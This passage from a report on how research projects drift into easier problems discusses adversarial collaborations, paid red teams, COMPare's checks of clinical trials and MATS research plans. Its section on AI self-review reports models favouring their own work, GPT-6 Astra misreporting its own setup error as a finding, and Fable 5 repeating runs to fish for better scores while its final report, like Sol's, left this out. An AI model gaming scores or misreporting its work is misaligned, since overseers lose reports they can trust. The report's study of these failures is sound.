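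The project, the Cogitate Consortium, published its plan in Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023), *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*, two years before the results. Stanislas Dehaene, a leading workspace theorist, co-wrote it with Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch, who support the rival theory. The plan fixed the predictions, the criteria for passing or failing, and how each outcome would be interpreted.

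In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) reported an experiment in which 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for between half a second and a second and a half. Researchers measured blood flow in the brains of 120 people and magnetic fields in 102. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. Neutral teams, not the theorists, collected and analysed the data. For the blood-flow and magnetic-field scans, the teams adjusted their methods on a third of the data and ran the final analysis on the rest.

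| Question | Workspace prediction | Integrated information prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is information about the picture? | The front of the brain has it | The back has it, and the front adds nothing | Both areas distinguished faces from objects, but only the back reliably showed which way a face pointed |
| What happens while the picture is visible? | A burst of activity at the front when it appears and another when it disappears | Activity at the back for as long as it is visible | The front responded at the start but not at the end; the back showed some lasting activity |
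| Which areas synchronise? | The front and the areas specialised for faces or objects, briefly | Areas within the back, throughout | The measure chosen in advance supported neither prediction |

Ferrante and colleagues consider the missing burst at the end the most serious failure for the workspace theory. None of the 655 electrodes in the prefrontal areas showed the predicted pattern in the main analysis, although the same method found it in ten electrodes elsewhere. The most direct challenge to integrated information theory was the lack of lasting synchronisation at the back of the brain. That failure is somewhat easier to excuse, because few electrodes were in the early visual areas. A different, exploratory measure of connectivity did fit the workspace prediction.

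The consortium declined to name a winner and asked readers to weigh the evidence themselves. The two groups of theorists added their own interpretations alongside the consortium's. They had plenty of room to do so because the study tested each theory's predictions about where and when brain activity occurs, and the mathematical or computational ideas behind those predictions are hard to test. A theorist could keep the theory and propose that the network is in another part of the brain.

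This gap between the test and the theories isn't problem substitution, because Ferrante and colleagues state it openly and explain why they accepted it. They also discuss a possible objection that, because everybody could see every picture clearly, the experiment tracks how the brain processes pictures rather than what makes a person conscious of them. They answer that they were trying to challenge the theories, and that it counts against a theory if people are conscious of a picture without the brain activity the theory requires. This answer works well for the failed predictions but less well for the successful ones, because activity at the back of the brain that lasts as long as the picture might come from vision alone.

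*Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) argues that the lesson about the measurements is more consequential than the one people usually draw about the theories. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) plan further tests of both theories in monkeys and mice, which they describe in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

### A happiness scale that measured unhappiness

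In 2010 Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that happiness rises with income only up to about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth reported that it keeps rising well beyond that. Kahneman and Killingsworth decided that both findings were probably sound and asked Mellers to help them find out how both could be right, in a collaboration that did not include Deaton.

In *Income and emotional well-being*, Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) reanalysed Killingsworth's data and found both patterns. The data came from 33,391 employed Americans who rated their feelings on a continuous scale whenever their phones prompted them. Among the least happy 15 to 20%, happiness rose with income up to about $100,000 and then levelled off. Among happier people it kept rising, and among the happiest it rose faster above $100,000 than below.

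Kahneman and Deaton had missed this because they used a survey with yes-or-no questions, such as whether people had felt happiness during a lot of the previous day. Suppose everyone above 40 on a 100-point scale of happiness says yes. Someone who rises from 30 to 50 changes their answer from no to yes, but someone who rises from 70 to 90 says yes both times, so their improvement doesn't show up in the results. At high incomes, the average score for positive feelings was already 89% of the maximum. The questions could therefore distinguish between degrees of unhappiness but hardly between degrees of happiness. Killingsworth and colleagues compare them to a test that nearly all healthy elderly people pass, which can measure dementia but not normal intelligence.

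Kahneman and Deaton set out to study happiness but, without realizing it, used more than 450,000 responses to study something else. This is very close to problem substitution. The adversarial collaboration exposed it and changed the question from whether money stops making people happier to which people it stops helping.

Killingsworth had also made a mistake by looking only at averages, which can hide opposite trends among happy and unhappy people. Kahneman and Deaton had relied on averages too, so an adversarial collaboration can evidently reveal an assumption that both sides share.

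The collaboration did so in favourable conditions, though. The two published studies contradicted each other, so the researchers had something to explain. If Killingsworth had used the same yes-or-no questions, he would probably have found the same plateau, and nobody would have had a reason to look again. The correction came 13 years after the original paper, and Killingsworth and colleagues say they were lucky that the two sets of results fitted together so closely. The practical stakes were also modest, since median happiness differed by only about five points out of 100 between people with household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000.

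### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

Some disputes have no experiment that could settle them soon. In 2022, researchers affiliated with the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which subject experts and generalist forecasters disagreed widely about threats to humanity. The following spring, the institute brought together 22 people to find out why they disagreed about AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes two groups of 11 people, one sceptical about AI risk and the other concerned about it. The sceptics were nine "superforecasters", who are generalists with strong forecasting records, and two subject experts. The concerned participants were all subject experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by people in the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks,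 both groups read background material, wrote forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

Their forecasts of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 moved very little:

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

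Many participants said their changes were not due to arguments made during the project. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the deadlock, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

The participants also looked for cruxes, here questions that would be answered by 2030 and would shift their forecasts as much as possible. One of the best would narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between a typical pair of opponents by an average of about 1.2 points, or roughly 5%. One of the strongest was whether METR, which evaluates AI models, or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The two groups' best cruxes mostly differed. The concerned group chose questions about alignment research, while the sceptics chose questions about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power. Both groups also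 said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their own peers changed their minds.

Most of the disagreement was about the longer term. The groups differed on how soon AI would far surpass humans, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Both thought powerful AI was about 90% likely to arrive by 2100, but the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. The groups gave fairly similar chances of AI causing extinction or other severe harm within the next thousand years, with the concerned group at 40% and the sceptics at 30%.

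Deeper assumptions also mattered. The sceptics started from the idea that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived.

*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025) is a later paper on this work by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. According to the summary on the Wharton School's *Philip Eyrikson Tetlock* page, it covers two studies and reports that neither group changed its long-term estimates. Four months of discussion in the 2022 tournament had also made no real difference to either side.

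The exercise did produce a useful warning about drift. Both groups found that some popular topics, including the near-term economic effects of AI and progress in many of its capabilities, were weak cruxes. A research team hoping to settle the argument about extinction could spend years measuring economic effects without changing either side's forecast much, and it could learn this in advance by asking both sides.

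Even so, the group had only 22 people, and they agreed only on what certain answers would mean, some of which won't be known until 2030. The institute also says that its definition of "AI takeover" may not match people's intuitions about which futures are good or bad. So careful opponents can work with a definition for weeks without being sure that it captures what they care about.

### Whether it matters that few people change their minds

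*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on how participants see the method. The researchers surveyed or interviewed 29 participants from 13 projects. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Nobody said the results had favoured the other side. Five thought their opponents should have changed their views more than they did.

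Isch, Philip Tetlock and Cory Clark, the last two among the method's main advocates, argue that many of these disputes have no outright winner because each theory holds under different conditions. For example, *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025) tested three rival ideas about which political groups are slowest to update their beliefs. Across 6,181 participants, the differences between groups were so small that the researchers advised against broad claims of a strong link between politics and belief updating. In such a case, all sides can reasonably become more cautious without any side having lost. But people also say "we were both partly right" to avoid admitting defeat, and Isch and colleagues accept that motivated reasoning may be part of the explanation.

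Their case for the method is strongest on test design. They argue that publishing a plan in advance and sharing data make research more transparent but don't stop a team from testing a narrow version of an idea and then making a broad claim about it. An opponent has a reason to object while the design can still change. Arbiters told Isch and colleagues that they could see what choices each team would have made alone, and how those choices would have led to confident, contradictory results. One participant liked that everyone had to agree beforehand on "what a good project looked like".

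For detecting drift, the need for the opponent's consent matters more than whether anyone changes their mind. In most of the other practices, the critic has to persuade the team before anything happens. In an adversarial collaboration, the team can't go ahead until the opponent agrees, so it may run a better test while still thinking that the objection is wrong.

The main objection is the effort required. Most participants found the work harder than an ordinary project, largely because of long discussions about definitions and methods. Isch and colleagues reply that the effort can save time later through quicker peer review and fewer hostile exchanges after publication. Software may also reduce the effort. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, examined whether language models could organise the information, structure the debate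 and suggest experiments in a dispute about how people perceive minority faces. The two sides would still have to agree on the test, which seems to take the most time.

Selection bias is harder to answer. Isch and colleagues wrote to 87 people, but nobody who had started a collaboration and not finished it replied. So it isn't surprising that no respondent rated the work as worse than their other research, or that 27 of the 29 said they would do it again, nine of them with reservations. Researchers who suspect their theory is weak also have a good reason to refuse to collaborate. Isch and colleagues suggest recruiting a theory's less prominent supporters when its main proponents decline, and asking journals to organise the collaborations. Either might help, but a journal can't easily make a reluctant opponent take the work seriously.

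### Choosing an opponent for the lie-detection team

Suppose the lie-detection team invites a researcher who thinks a model that lies on request is only playing a part. The team proposes to test its classifier on a thousand new instructed lies. She refuses, because no result from that test would change her mind. To keep her, the team has to include spontaneous lies and write down what each outcome would mean. If the classifier recognises the spontaneous lies, she will accept that it detects more than acting. If it doesn't, the team will stop describing its work as detecting deception. This written agreement links the test to the claim, which makes it hard to miss that the team had substituted instructed lies for deception.

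Suppose it instead invites a rival laboratory that thinks a much simpler classifier would do just as well. They disagree strongly, but both are happy to settle the matter with a test on a thousand new instructed lies. They register their predictions, a neutral colleague runs it, and they publish together.

Whatever the result, it provides almost no evidence about whether instructed lies resemble other lies, because each side would have made the same predictions whether or not they do. A reader who thought beforehand that a close resemblance was 60% likely should still think so afterwards. The joint paper could even make matters worse, because other groups may decide to use the dataset now that two rivals and a neutral arbiter have approved it.

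Sometimes both sides learn from the results what they had missed. Hertwig and Kahneman noticed the effect of the unrelated items because the second experiment surprised them. A participant in Isch and colleagues' survey recalled realising that "we should have measured this (but didn't)", and said that both sides had changed their opinions. The rivals in the example may not be surprised, because they would expect an accurate classifier.

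The team should therefore choose an opponent who disputes the claim in its title. The protocol normally begins after publication, but the lead could easily check for this in month ten by sending a few critics the planned title and a description of the test, and asking each what result would change their mind. A critic who names an accuracy figure on the existing dataset probably shares the team's assumption, while one who asks for different lies has pointed to the gap. Some critics won't accept any test, so the lead should also ask what they would expect to see if the team were right.

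## Red teams for research and comparison with the written aim

An adversarial collaboration needs an opponent who disputes the right claim and can commit months to the project. A team without such an opponent can still red-team its own work. The term comes from a military practice in which a red team attacks something and a blue team defends it (FORRT's *Red Teams*).

Researchers can look for faults themselves, pay other people to look, or compare the finished work with a dated statement of what they meant to do. Comparison makes the first step towards changing the project easier, because a critic only has to notice that the two documents don't match instead of having to think of an objection.

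### Paying people to find faults

In a 2018 post for the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, the psychologist Ruben Arslan offered to pay up to €760 for errors found in his own work. Only one of his papers had not yet needed a correction, and it was also the only one in which a co-author had independently redone some of his central analyses. Arslan thought this was probably a coincidence, but he still urged the people he supervised to have their code reviewed.

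Daniël Lakens, a psychologist at Eindhoven University of Technology, wanted researchers to recruit critics much earlier. According to the university's magazine, *Cursor*, he argued in a *Nature* column that they should invite outsiders to examine each phase of a project, and perhaps pay them for each error they found. *The Red Team Challenge (Part 3)* (Lakens and Tiokhin, 2020) describes a smaller version that he and some colleagues then tried. Nicholas Coles and three co-authors volunteered a psychology manuscript they were ready to submit to a journal. The organisers picked five critics at random from 22 volunteers, one for each of five areas: the psychology of emotion, study design, statistics, computer code and a "wildcard". Each critic received $200 and had three weeks to look for errors, with full access to the materials, data and code. The organisers also gave money to charity for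 every critical error, and Arslan decided which errors counted.

The critics sent in 107 reports, which Arslan reduced to 18 separate critical issues. Five were major. Lakens and Tiokhin don't say how many concerned the question the study asked and how many concerned its execution, but their descriptions allow a rough count:

| Kind of fault | Number | What the critics found |
|---|---|---|
| Minor, execution or reporting | 13 | Problems with rerunning the code, and unclear descriptions of the procedure |
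| Major, execution or reporting | 3 | A weak power analysis (the calculation of how many participants a study needs), a wrongly reported test, and missing information about the sample |
| Major, closer to the question | 2 | Unknown limitations of a key manipulation, the thing researchers vary to see its effect |

The two faults in the last row matter most for drift. If a manipulation doesn't do what its name suggests, a study can end up being about something else. But both are faults in how the study tried to answer its question. None of the 18 issues, as described, was that Coles and his colleagues had asked the wrong question.

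The trial led Coles and his co-authors to hold back the manuscript and start a new study to deal with some of the problems. Few of the experiments on these practices measured whether any action followed. The stipends and donations came to $1,660, which is cheap if it prevents a misleading paper. But this was one manuscript from authors who had volunteered for criticism, and Lakens and Tiokhin conclude only that such a project is feasible. They also thought it obvious that the study would have been much better if someone had raised the same issues before it began.

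The organisers might have hoped that the wildcard would ask more basic questions. Tiago Lubiana, who took that place, recalls in *The Red Team Challenge (Part 4)* (2020) that he knew nothing about psychology but thought he could spot some statistical mistakes and look at the code. This was a sensible role for an outsider, because coding errors are much the same in every field and pointing them out takes less confidence than telling four psychologists that they have studied the wrong thing.

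A larger programme, ERROR, pays reviewers to examine published, highly cited papers. Elson, Hussey and colleagues explain in *ERЯOR* that reviewers earn more for finding more serious errors, and that the papers' authors are also paid if their work proves reliable. They want to know how common different errors are and whether looking for them is worth the cost. Dementia Researcher's *Cash for catching scientific errors* reports that reviewers check code, statistical analyses and citations, all of which concern how a study was carried out.

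The results so far fit that list. Malte Elson of the University of Bern reported in *The ERROR project* that the programme had published four of about 100 planned reviews by July 2025, and that one had found a major error affecting a core conclusion. That paper was a 2018 study by Hehman and colleagues, and ERROR (2025) recommended seeking a correction. The first review had found only minor faults that didn't affect the results, according to The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders*, and the journal's editor saw no need to correct them. Another review, of a 2019 paper on genetically modified food, attributed some of the problems to typing mistakes.

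One major error in four papers would be alarming if the rate held for the other 96, but four papers are too few to tell. The figure may also understate the rate in the literature as a whole, because ERROR examines a paper only if its authors agree, and authors who suspect a serious mistake have a reason to refuse. Neither programme can show how often paid critics would notice that a project's problem had changed. Reviewers who earn money for finding errors will probably look first for errors that are easy to prove, and a miscalculated average is much easier to prove than a poor choice of question.

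### Comparing clinical trials with their plans

Medicine has the best records for testing the third form, because researchers are supposed to register a clinical trial before it starts and list the outcomes they will measure to judge the treatment. A primary outcome is one the trial mainly exists to measure. Anyone can later compare the list with the published report.

In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) compared planned with reported outcomes for every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. For each of the 67 trials, they looked for a protocol dated before the trial began, or a registry entry if they couldn't find one. One researcher checked every planned outcome against the full report and its appendices, a second verified the work, and a senior colleague verified it again. If the trialists had changed an outcome and said so, COMPare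 counted it as correctly reported, since there can be good reasons for a change.

Even by that lenient rule, 58 of the 67 trials had discrepancies. Of 97 planned primary outcomes, 19 were missing from the reports and another four appeared only as secondary outcomes. Of 818 planned secondary outcomes, 367 were missing. The reports also contained 365 new outcomes that the authors had not declared as new, an average of 5.4 per trial.

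Goldacre and colleagues checked for these changes without asking whether a researcher had hidden a bad result, forgotten the plan or found a better measure. This helps detect drift because a team that has drifted in good faith has nothing to hide and may have no suspicions for a premortem or a critic to bring out. But because the check ignores the reasons for a change, a discrepancy alone is not evidence of problem substitution, and somebody still has to ask whether the new measure answers the original question.

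The check seems to have been accurate. After the team put all its coding online, it learned of two mistakes among 756 discrepancies. In both, the authors had reported the outcome under a very different name. There could be more mistakes that nobody pointed out, but authors and editors had good reason to look for them.

A dispute over a hepatitis C drug trial shows why matching the words in a plan and a report isn't enough. The trial had planned to measure whether patients were still free of the virus four weeks after treatment ended. COMPare recorded this outcome as missing. The *New England Journal of Medicine* objected that the report gave virus levels for week four, but this was the fourth week of a 12-week treatment, when patients were still taking the drug. A drug could easily do well on one measure and badly on the other if the virus returns once patients stop taking it.

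Comparison can only detect changes made after someone wrote the aim down. If researchers wanted to know whether a drug helps people live longer but registered its effect on a blood test as the outcome, they could report exactly what they had planned and pass the comparison. There may also be no single plan to compare with. For one trial, COMPare found three different sets of planned outcomes from the same period, in two registries and a protocol.

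### Why the letters changed so little

Goldacre and colleagues wrote to the journals about all 58 trials, giving only the discrepancies and the guideline that each report had broken. The journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected all 31 letters they received. *The Lancet* printed most of its letters, but took 150 days on average. The *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine* posted theirs online straight away. Goldacre and colleagues mention one formal correction, by the *BMJ*.

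In the terms of this report, the team had spotted the problem and had said so in every case, and the process mostly failed at acceptance. All five journals were on the list of those endorsing the guidelines, known as CONSORT, which ask authors to declare and explain any change to a trial's outcomes. Yet the editors raised various objections to applying them:

- *Annals* suggested that a change didn't matter if it left the main results intact. Its editors wrote that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship."
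- *JAMA* said that errors in a registry were more a matter for the people who ran the registry.
- The *New England Journal* said that interested readers could make the comparison themselves. It had taken COMPare between one and seven hours per trial.
- Both *JAMA* and the *New England Journal* said that they had no room for every planned outcome, although the reports had found room for hundreds of unplanned ones.

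The trials' own authors did little better. *The Lancet* printed most of its letters with replies from the authors, and according to Goldacre and colleagues, most of those replies contained further misunderstandings about correct reporting.

The editors had a point about judgment, because a plan written before a trial can be wrong, and forbidding every change would force researchers to keep bad measures. But CONSORT allows changes as long as authors disclose them. The authors had declared only 13.7% of the new outcomes, so readers usually couldn't tell that an outcome had been added and judge whether it should have been.

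Coles and his co-authors responded very differently to their critics. They had invited the criticism and received it before publication, when they could still change the paper without a public correction. COMPare's letters came from strangers after publication and went to editors who had already approved the reports. These differences could easily explain the contrast, although one willing team isn't enough to prove it. A research group that wants its comparison to lead to changes should therefore make it before releasing anything, and give the job to someone who can delay the release.

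### AI systems that check their own research

Many researchers could now give either the attack or the comparison to a language model, but that model may also have done much of the research and would then be judging its own work. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) summarises earlier studies in which models rated their own writing and judgments above those of other models. Models still favoured their own judgments, and those of related models, after researchers accounted for quality, though part of the overall preference could be fair because some models do write better than others. A team that wants an independent critic should probably avoid models from the same family as the one that did the research.

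Better models don't seem to solve this. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could make it worse. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that several of the strongest models preferred their own output to better work by people when Epoch AI, a research group, tried them on tasks from its own work.

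There is some contrary evidence. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) had four models write drafts under rules that a computer program can check. When the program confirmed that a draft broke a rule and that an edit would fix it, the model had to accept or reject the edit. The models showed little or no extra resistance to correcting their own text.

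These findings may be compatible. A model has less room to favour itself when a program has already established that a draft breaks a rule than when the model must judge which of two reports is better. This suggests, but does not show, that a model is more reliable when it checks a study against a detailed written aim than when asked whether the study is good. The check still requires judgment, because no program can confirm, for example, that an instructed lie is a fair substitute for a spontaneous one.

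*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot study at Epoch AI in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tested what other models could do. Astra set the limit on the models' output too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The setup error had changed the question from what the models could do to what they could do within that limit. A reader could have discovered this by checking the finding against the original aim and the settings, but not from the finding alone.

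*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes another Epoch test in which the written account was misleading, though in a different way. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 hours of computing to invent a new way of training models. Both struggled and began repeating nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that the repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its final report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. People at Epoch had to check every result.

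This case shows that comparing the aim with the final report can fail. The task was to find a new method that improved performance, and both reports described something that sounded like one. Finding the problem required comparing the task with the record of what the models had done. The case was not problem substitution as defined here, though, because the transcripts show that both models recognised the repeats would inflate their scores.

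### What the lie-detection team would have to hand over

The three forms of self-red-teaming need different things from the lie-detection team in month ten:

| Form | What it needs | Would it reveal the swap? |
|---|---|---|
| The team attacks its own work | The work, and a few hours | Only if someone already doubts the dataset or happens to think of it |
| Paid critics | The prompts, data and code, the planned title, and some money | Possibly, if a critic reads the prompts with the title in mind |
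| Comparison with a dated aim | A specific aim from before the swap, and a record of what the team measured | Probably, if the aim is specific enough |

If the team attacks its own work, it will probably find the same faults in the prompts and labels that its premortem would. Paid critics have a better chance of noticing the drift because they are new to the dataset. Suppose the team hires five. The statistician and the programmer find ordinary faults in the tests and the code. The wildcard knows little about language models, so she opens the file of prompts. The first prompt tells the model to lie. She may wonder whether this is the kind of deception in the title, or she may assume that this is standard in the field and go back to checking for typing errors.

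Whether a red team catches a change of problem could depend on its instructions. A research team that asks for errors in "our detector of instructed lies" has already told the critics to accept the easier problem. It could instead give them the original proposal and offer its highest payment for any gap between the proposal and the data. In the Coles trial, the top rate of $100 was for major issues that might invalidate the study's inferences. Replacing the original problem with an easier one would qualify, because the accuracy figure would no longer support the claim about deception. Neither the trial nor ERROR tested a reward specifically for finding such a gap.

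The lead can compare the project with its written aim without hiring anyone. The proposal's first sentence is about whether a language model deceives its users. Beneath it, she writes that the team has measured how often a classifier recognises lies that the team told the model to produce. Someone outside the field could see that these are different. But a colleague who wants to defend the dataset could reply that a model lying on instruction is still deceiving, and the word "deceives" is broad enough to include that.

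A more specific aim would have made that reply harder. The proposal could have said that the main result would be the classifier's accuracy on false answers the model gives in ordinary conversations with users. The team could have written this without foreseeing the swap, since it only had to say where its examples would come from. Instructed lies don't come from ordinary conversations, so the mismatch would have been plain. Similarly, COMPare could tell the two fourth weeks apart in the hepatitis trial because the plan specified the timing of the measurement.

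The lead also has to base her description of the measurement on the dataset, not the draft report. In the draft, the team writes that the classifier detects deception with near-perfect accuracy. This matches the proposal almost word for word, because the team changed the problem but kept its name. If she asks a language model to compare the proposal with the draft's abstract, she may well get the answer that the project is on course.

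She could make the comparison long before month ten. When somebody suggested instructed lies in the second month, the team could have added a dated line to the proposal giving its reason for switching, as the CONSORT guidelines recommend for clinical trials. Anyone rereading the line could then check whether the reason still held. But a team that doesn't see the switch as a change of problem may not think it worth recording. Making the comparison on a fixed schedule, say every three months, would not depend on anyone noticing the switch.

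The team should also decide in advance what it will do about a mismatch, or it may find reasons to ignore one, as the journals did. The easiest remedy is to state in the title that the classifier detects instructed lies. That would make the report accurate, which is all COMPare asked of the trials. But to learn whether the model deceives its users, the team would have to go back to collecting spontaneous lies, which it gave up on in the second month.

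## Theory-of-change reviews in alignment training and funding

A theory of change records what a team meant to study, as a dated aim does, but also sets out step by step why the answer would matter. Alignment training programmes and funders often ask for one. Writing it can reveal drift, because when the problem changes, one step may no longer follow from the one before. But the author can easily word the steps so that the gap doesn't show. Reviewers also usually read the document while deciding whether to support a project, when there are few results to compare it with.

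### From a dataset to fewer deceived users

The lie-detection team might write this theory of change in month ten:

| Step | What must be true for the next step to follow |
|---|---|
| 1. The team collects labelled lies and honest answers | The labels are right, and the model's activations differ between the two |
| 2. A classifier learns to tell them apart | Lies told on request resemble the lies that models tell unasked (the swap) |
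| 3. The classifier recognises lies in ordinary conversations | It is cheap to run and raises few false alarms |
| 4. AI companies run it on the models they release | Staff follow up the alarms and know how to correct a model |
| 5. Companies correct the models that deceive | The corrected models don't start lying in ways the classifier misses |
| 6. Models mislead fewer users | |

Under the original plan, the team would have trained the classifier on lies the model told unasked, and step 3 would have followed closely from step 2. Switching to instructed lies added an assumption between the two steps. If the team wrote its theory of change at the start and never reread it, that assumption isn't written down anywhere.

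A new version could leave it out too. If step 2 reads "a classifier learns to detect deception", step 3 looks like the same result in a different setting, and few readers would question it.

The chain can also show where more work would help. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of success is 0.97 for the classifier on its own dataset, 0.5 for extending it to ordinary conversations, and 0.4 for everything after that. The chance that the whole chain works is 0.97 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 19.4%. Several more months on accuracy, the subject of the team's weekly meeting, might raise the 0.97 to 0.99 but the total only to 19.8%. Adding some spontaneous lies to the training data might raise the 0.5 to 0.6 and the total to 23.3%.

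### The MATS research plan

MATS is a fellowship that pairs new alignment researchers with experienced mentors for 10 to 12 weeks. Its largest cohort so far, in summer 2026, had about 120 fellows and 100 mentors. MATS's *Research Plan* (2024) sets out an assignment that fellows had to hand in partway through summer 2024. In two to five pages, they described a threat model (a way advanced AI could do serious harm), a theory of change for reducing that threat, the main ways the project could fail, and their reasons for choosing it. They also listed planned experiments and outputs, and what they might do after the programme. MATS estimated the assignment would take five to eight hours.

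Graders marked the plans out of 100:

| Part | Points | What graders looked for |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | 20 | Why the work is important, feasible and neglected by others |
| Theory of change | 40 | A reasonable mechanism, the key assumptions, possible failures and how to reduce them, any dangerous uses, and clear reasoning |
| Activities and outputs | 40 | Specific and measurable work that fits the time and resources, and enough information to judge whether the project succeeded |

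The marks for stating assumptions are the most useful part for detecting drift, but the lie-detection team could score well without mentioning its assumption that instructed lies resemble other lies. The team could list as assumptions that AI companies will want a detector and that the method will work on larger models, and it could list false alarms and a shortage of computing power as possible failures. These are all real concerns, and a grader who doesn't know where the lies came from has no particular reason to think another is missing.

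The 40 points for activities may even favour the easier problem. A team studying instructed lies can promise thousands of labelled examples, a clear accuracy figure and a paper by the end of the summer, while a team studying spontaneous lies would have to admit that it might not find enough to train anything. Achievable projects suit a short programme, and a fellow can openly choose instructed lies as a proxy task. But a fellow who hasn't noticed the difference between the two problems gains points for feasibility and probably loses few for relevance.

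The rubric has no item for checking later work against the plan. MATS allowed fellows to deviate somewhat from their plans, and warned that anyone whose project changed significantly during a later extension might need to ask their funder for advice. This warning only covers changes the fellow notices. Fellows could get comments on drafts from their mentors and peers, but MATS promised its own feedback only by the end of the summer, when fellows might have finished most of their experiments.

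MATS could add the missing check with fairly little extra work, because fellows already present their research at a symposium when the programme ends. Someone could compare each presentation with the plan and ask which step of the theory of change the results support. The lie-detection team's results would support step 2, although the team claims step 3 in its title.

### High marks for a drifted project

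In the winter of 2023–24, MATS used a rubric with the same three parts, and its alumni graded the plans. The median score was 76 out of 100 overall and 32 out of 40 for the theory of change. Fellows rated their own ability to construct theories of change at the start and end of the programme, and the average rose by 1.25 points on a 10-point scale.

Neither figure measures drift. Graders score a plan once and don't see what the fellow does next. A fellow may also have drifted before writing the plan, so the theory of change could be coherent but describe the wrong project. The self-ratings had no comparison group, and people who had just spent ten weeks among alignment researchers would probably feel they had improved even if they couldn't find a flawed step in their own work.

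MATS later tested whether a plan's score predicts how well the fellow does. *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* (2026) reports correlations of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 between scores and mentors' evaluations in three successive cohorts. Plan scores had almost no relationship with publications, although fellows in the latest cohort had had only about six months to publish. MATS concluded that the plans were worth keeping as a "forcing function" for fellows but not as a measure of their quality.

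This is a problem for anyone using the scores to choose researchers, but it is weak evidence about drift, because a fellow who switches to an easier problem may well publish sooner. Mentors' ratings may not reveal the switch. Mentors rate fellows on their commitment to the mission as well as on their skills, but MATS (2026) found that their four ratings mostly rose and fell together, so a mentor impressed by quick results may give high marks for everything.

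The requirement has changed several times since 2024. In its call for summer 2025 applicants, MATS (2025) said that the plan would guide fellows' work for the rest of the programme. It also said that a double-blind review of the plan and the mentor's endorsement would count heavily in deciding who got a 6-to-12-month extension. MATS then renamed it the Final Research Plan and changed the rubric. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* (2026) reports average scores of 79.8 for one cohort and 2.8 for the next, which can't be compared because the rubrics differ. On its *Winter 2026* page and the one for the following summer, MATS says that fellows "traditionally" submit a plan midway through the programme.

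*Applying to MATS* describes a more continuous process for summer 2026, in which fellows keep revising a plan and regularly discuss it with mentors and research managers. Each revision gives them another chance to notice that a step no longer follows. But if a fellow edits the plan to match the experiments, the two will always agree, so it would be wise to keep a dated copy of the first version.

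Conversations with research managers may be more useful than the document for noticing drift. Research managers meet most fellows every week and don't usually run the experiments themselves, which makes it easier for them to ask what the experiments are for. One mentor in winter 2023–24 said these meetings had brought up small problems that the mentor would probably have missed or found much later. This is only one mentor's impression, and the problems may not have involved drift.

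### A questionnaire for research papers

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed a shorter exercise, an "x-risk sheet" that researchers can attach to a paper. It has 15 questions about how the work affects existential risk, the risk of something that would permanently curtail humanity's potential. Researchers explain how the work reduces that risk, describe a future in which it would help, and tick boxes for weaknesses such as fragile results.

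One question, headed "Red Teaming", requires researchers to name a way their work could speed up general AI capabilities or bring a catastrophe closer. Hendrycks and Mazeika call it a devil's advocate question. On one completed sheet, for a set of text adventure games that test whether AI agents behave morally, the answer is that the researchers had modified a popular software library to make a language model run faster. This answer is candid, but it concerns a side effect. The lie-detection team could just as candidly answer that its detector might help someone train a better liar, without mentioning the swap.

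The opening question, which asks how the work reduces existential risk, did better in the examples. The sheet for the adventure games says that they give an agent few opportunities to seek power, a behaviour that many researchers worry about. Another sheet covers a method for protecting AI systems against small, deliberate changes to their inputs. The hope was that similar methods would stop an advanced AI from exploiting flaws in the goals people give it. The sheet says that the way of measuring those changes may not be relevant to goals, a gap similar to the one between instructed and spontaneous lies. However, Hendrycks and Mazeika supplied these examples to show how the sheet works, so the answers are probably more careful than an average researcher's.

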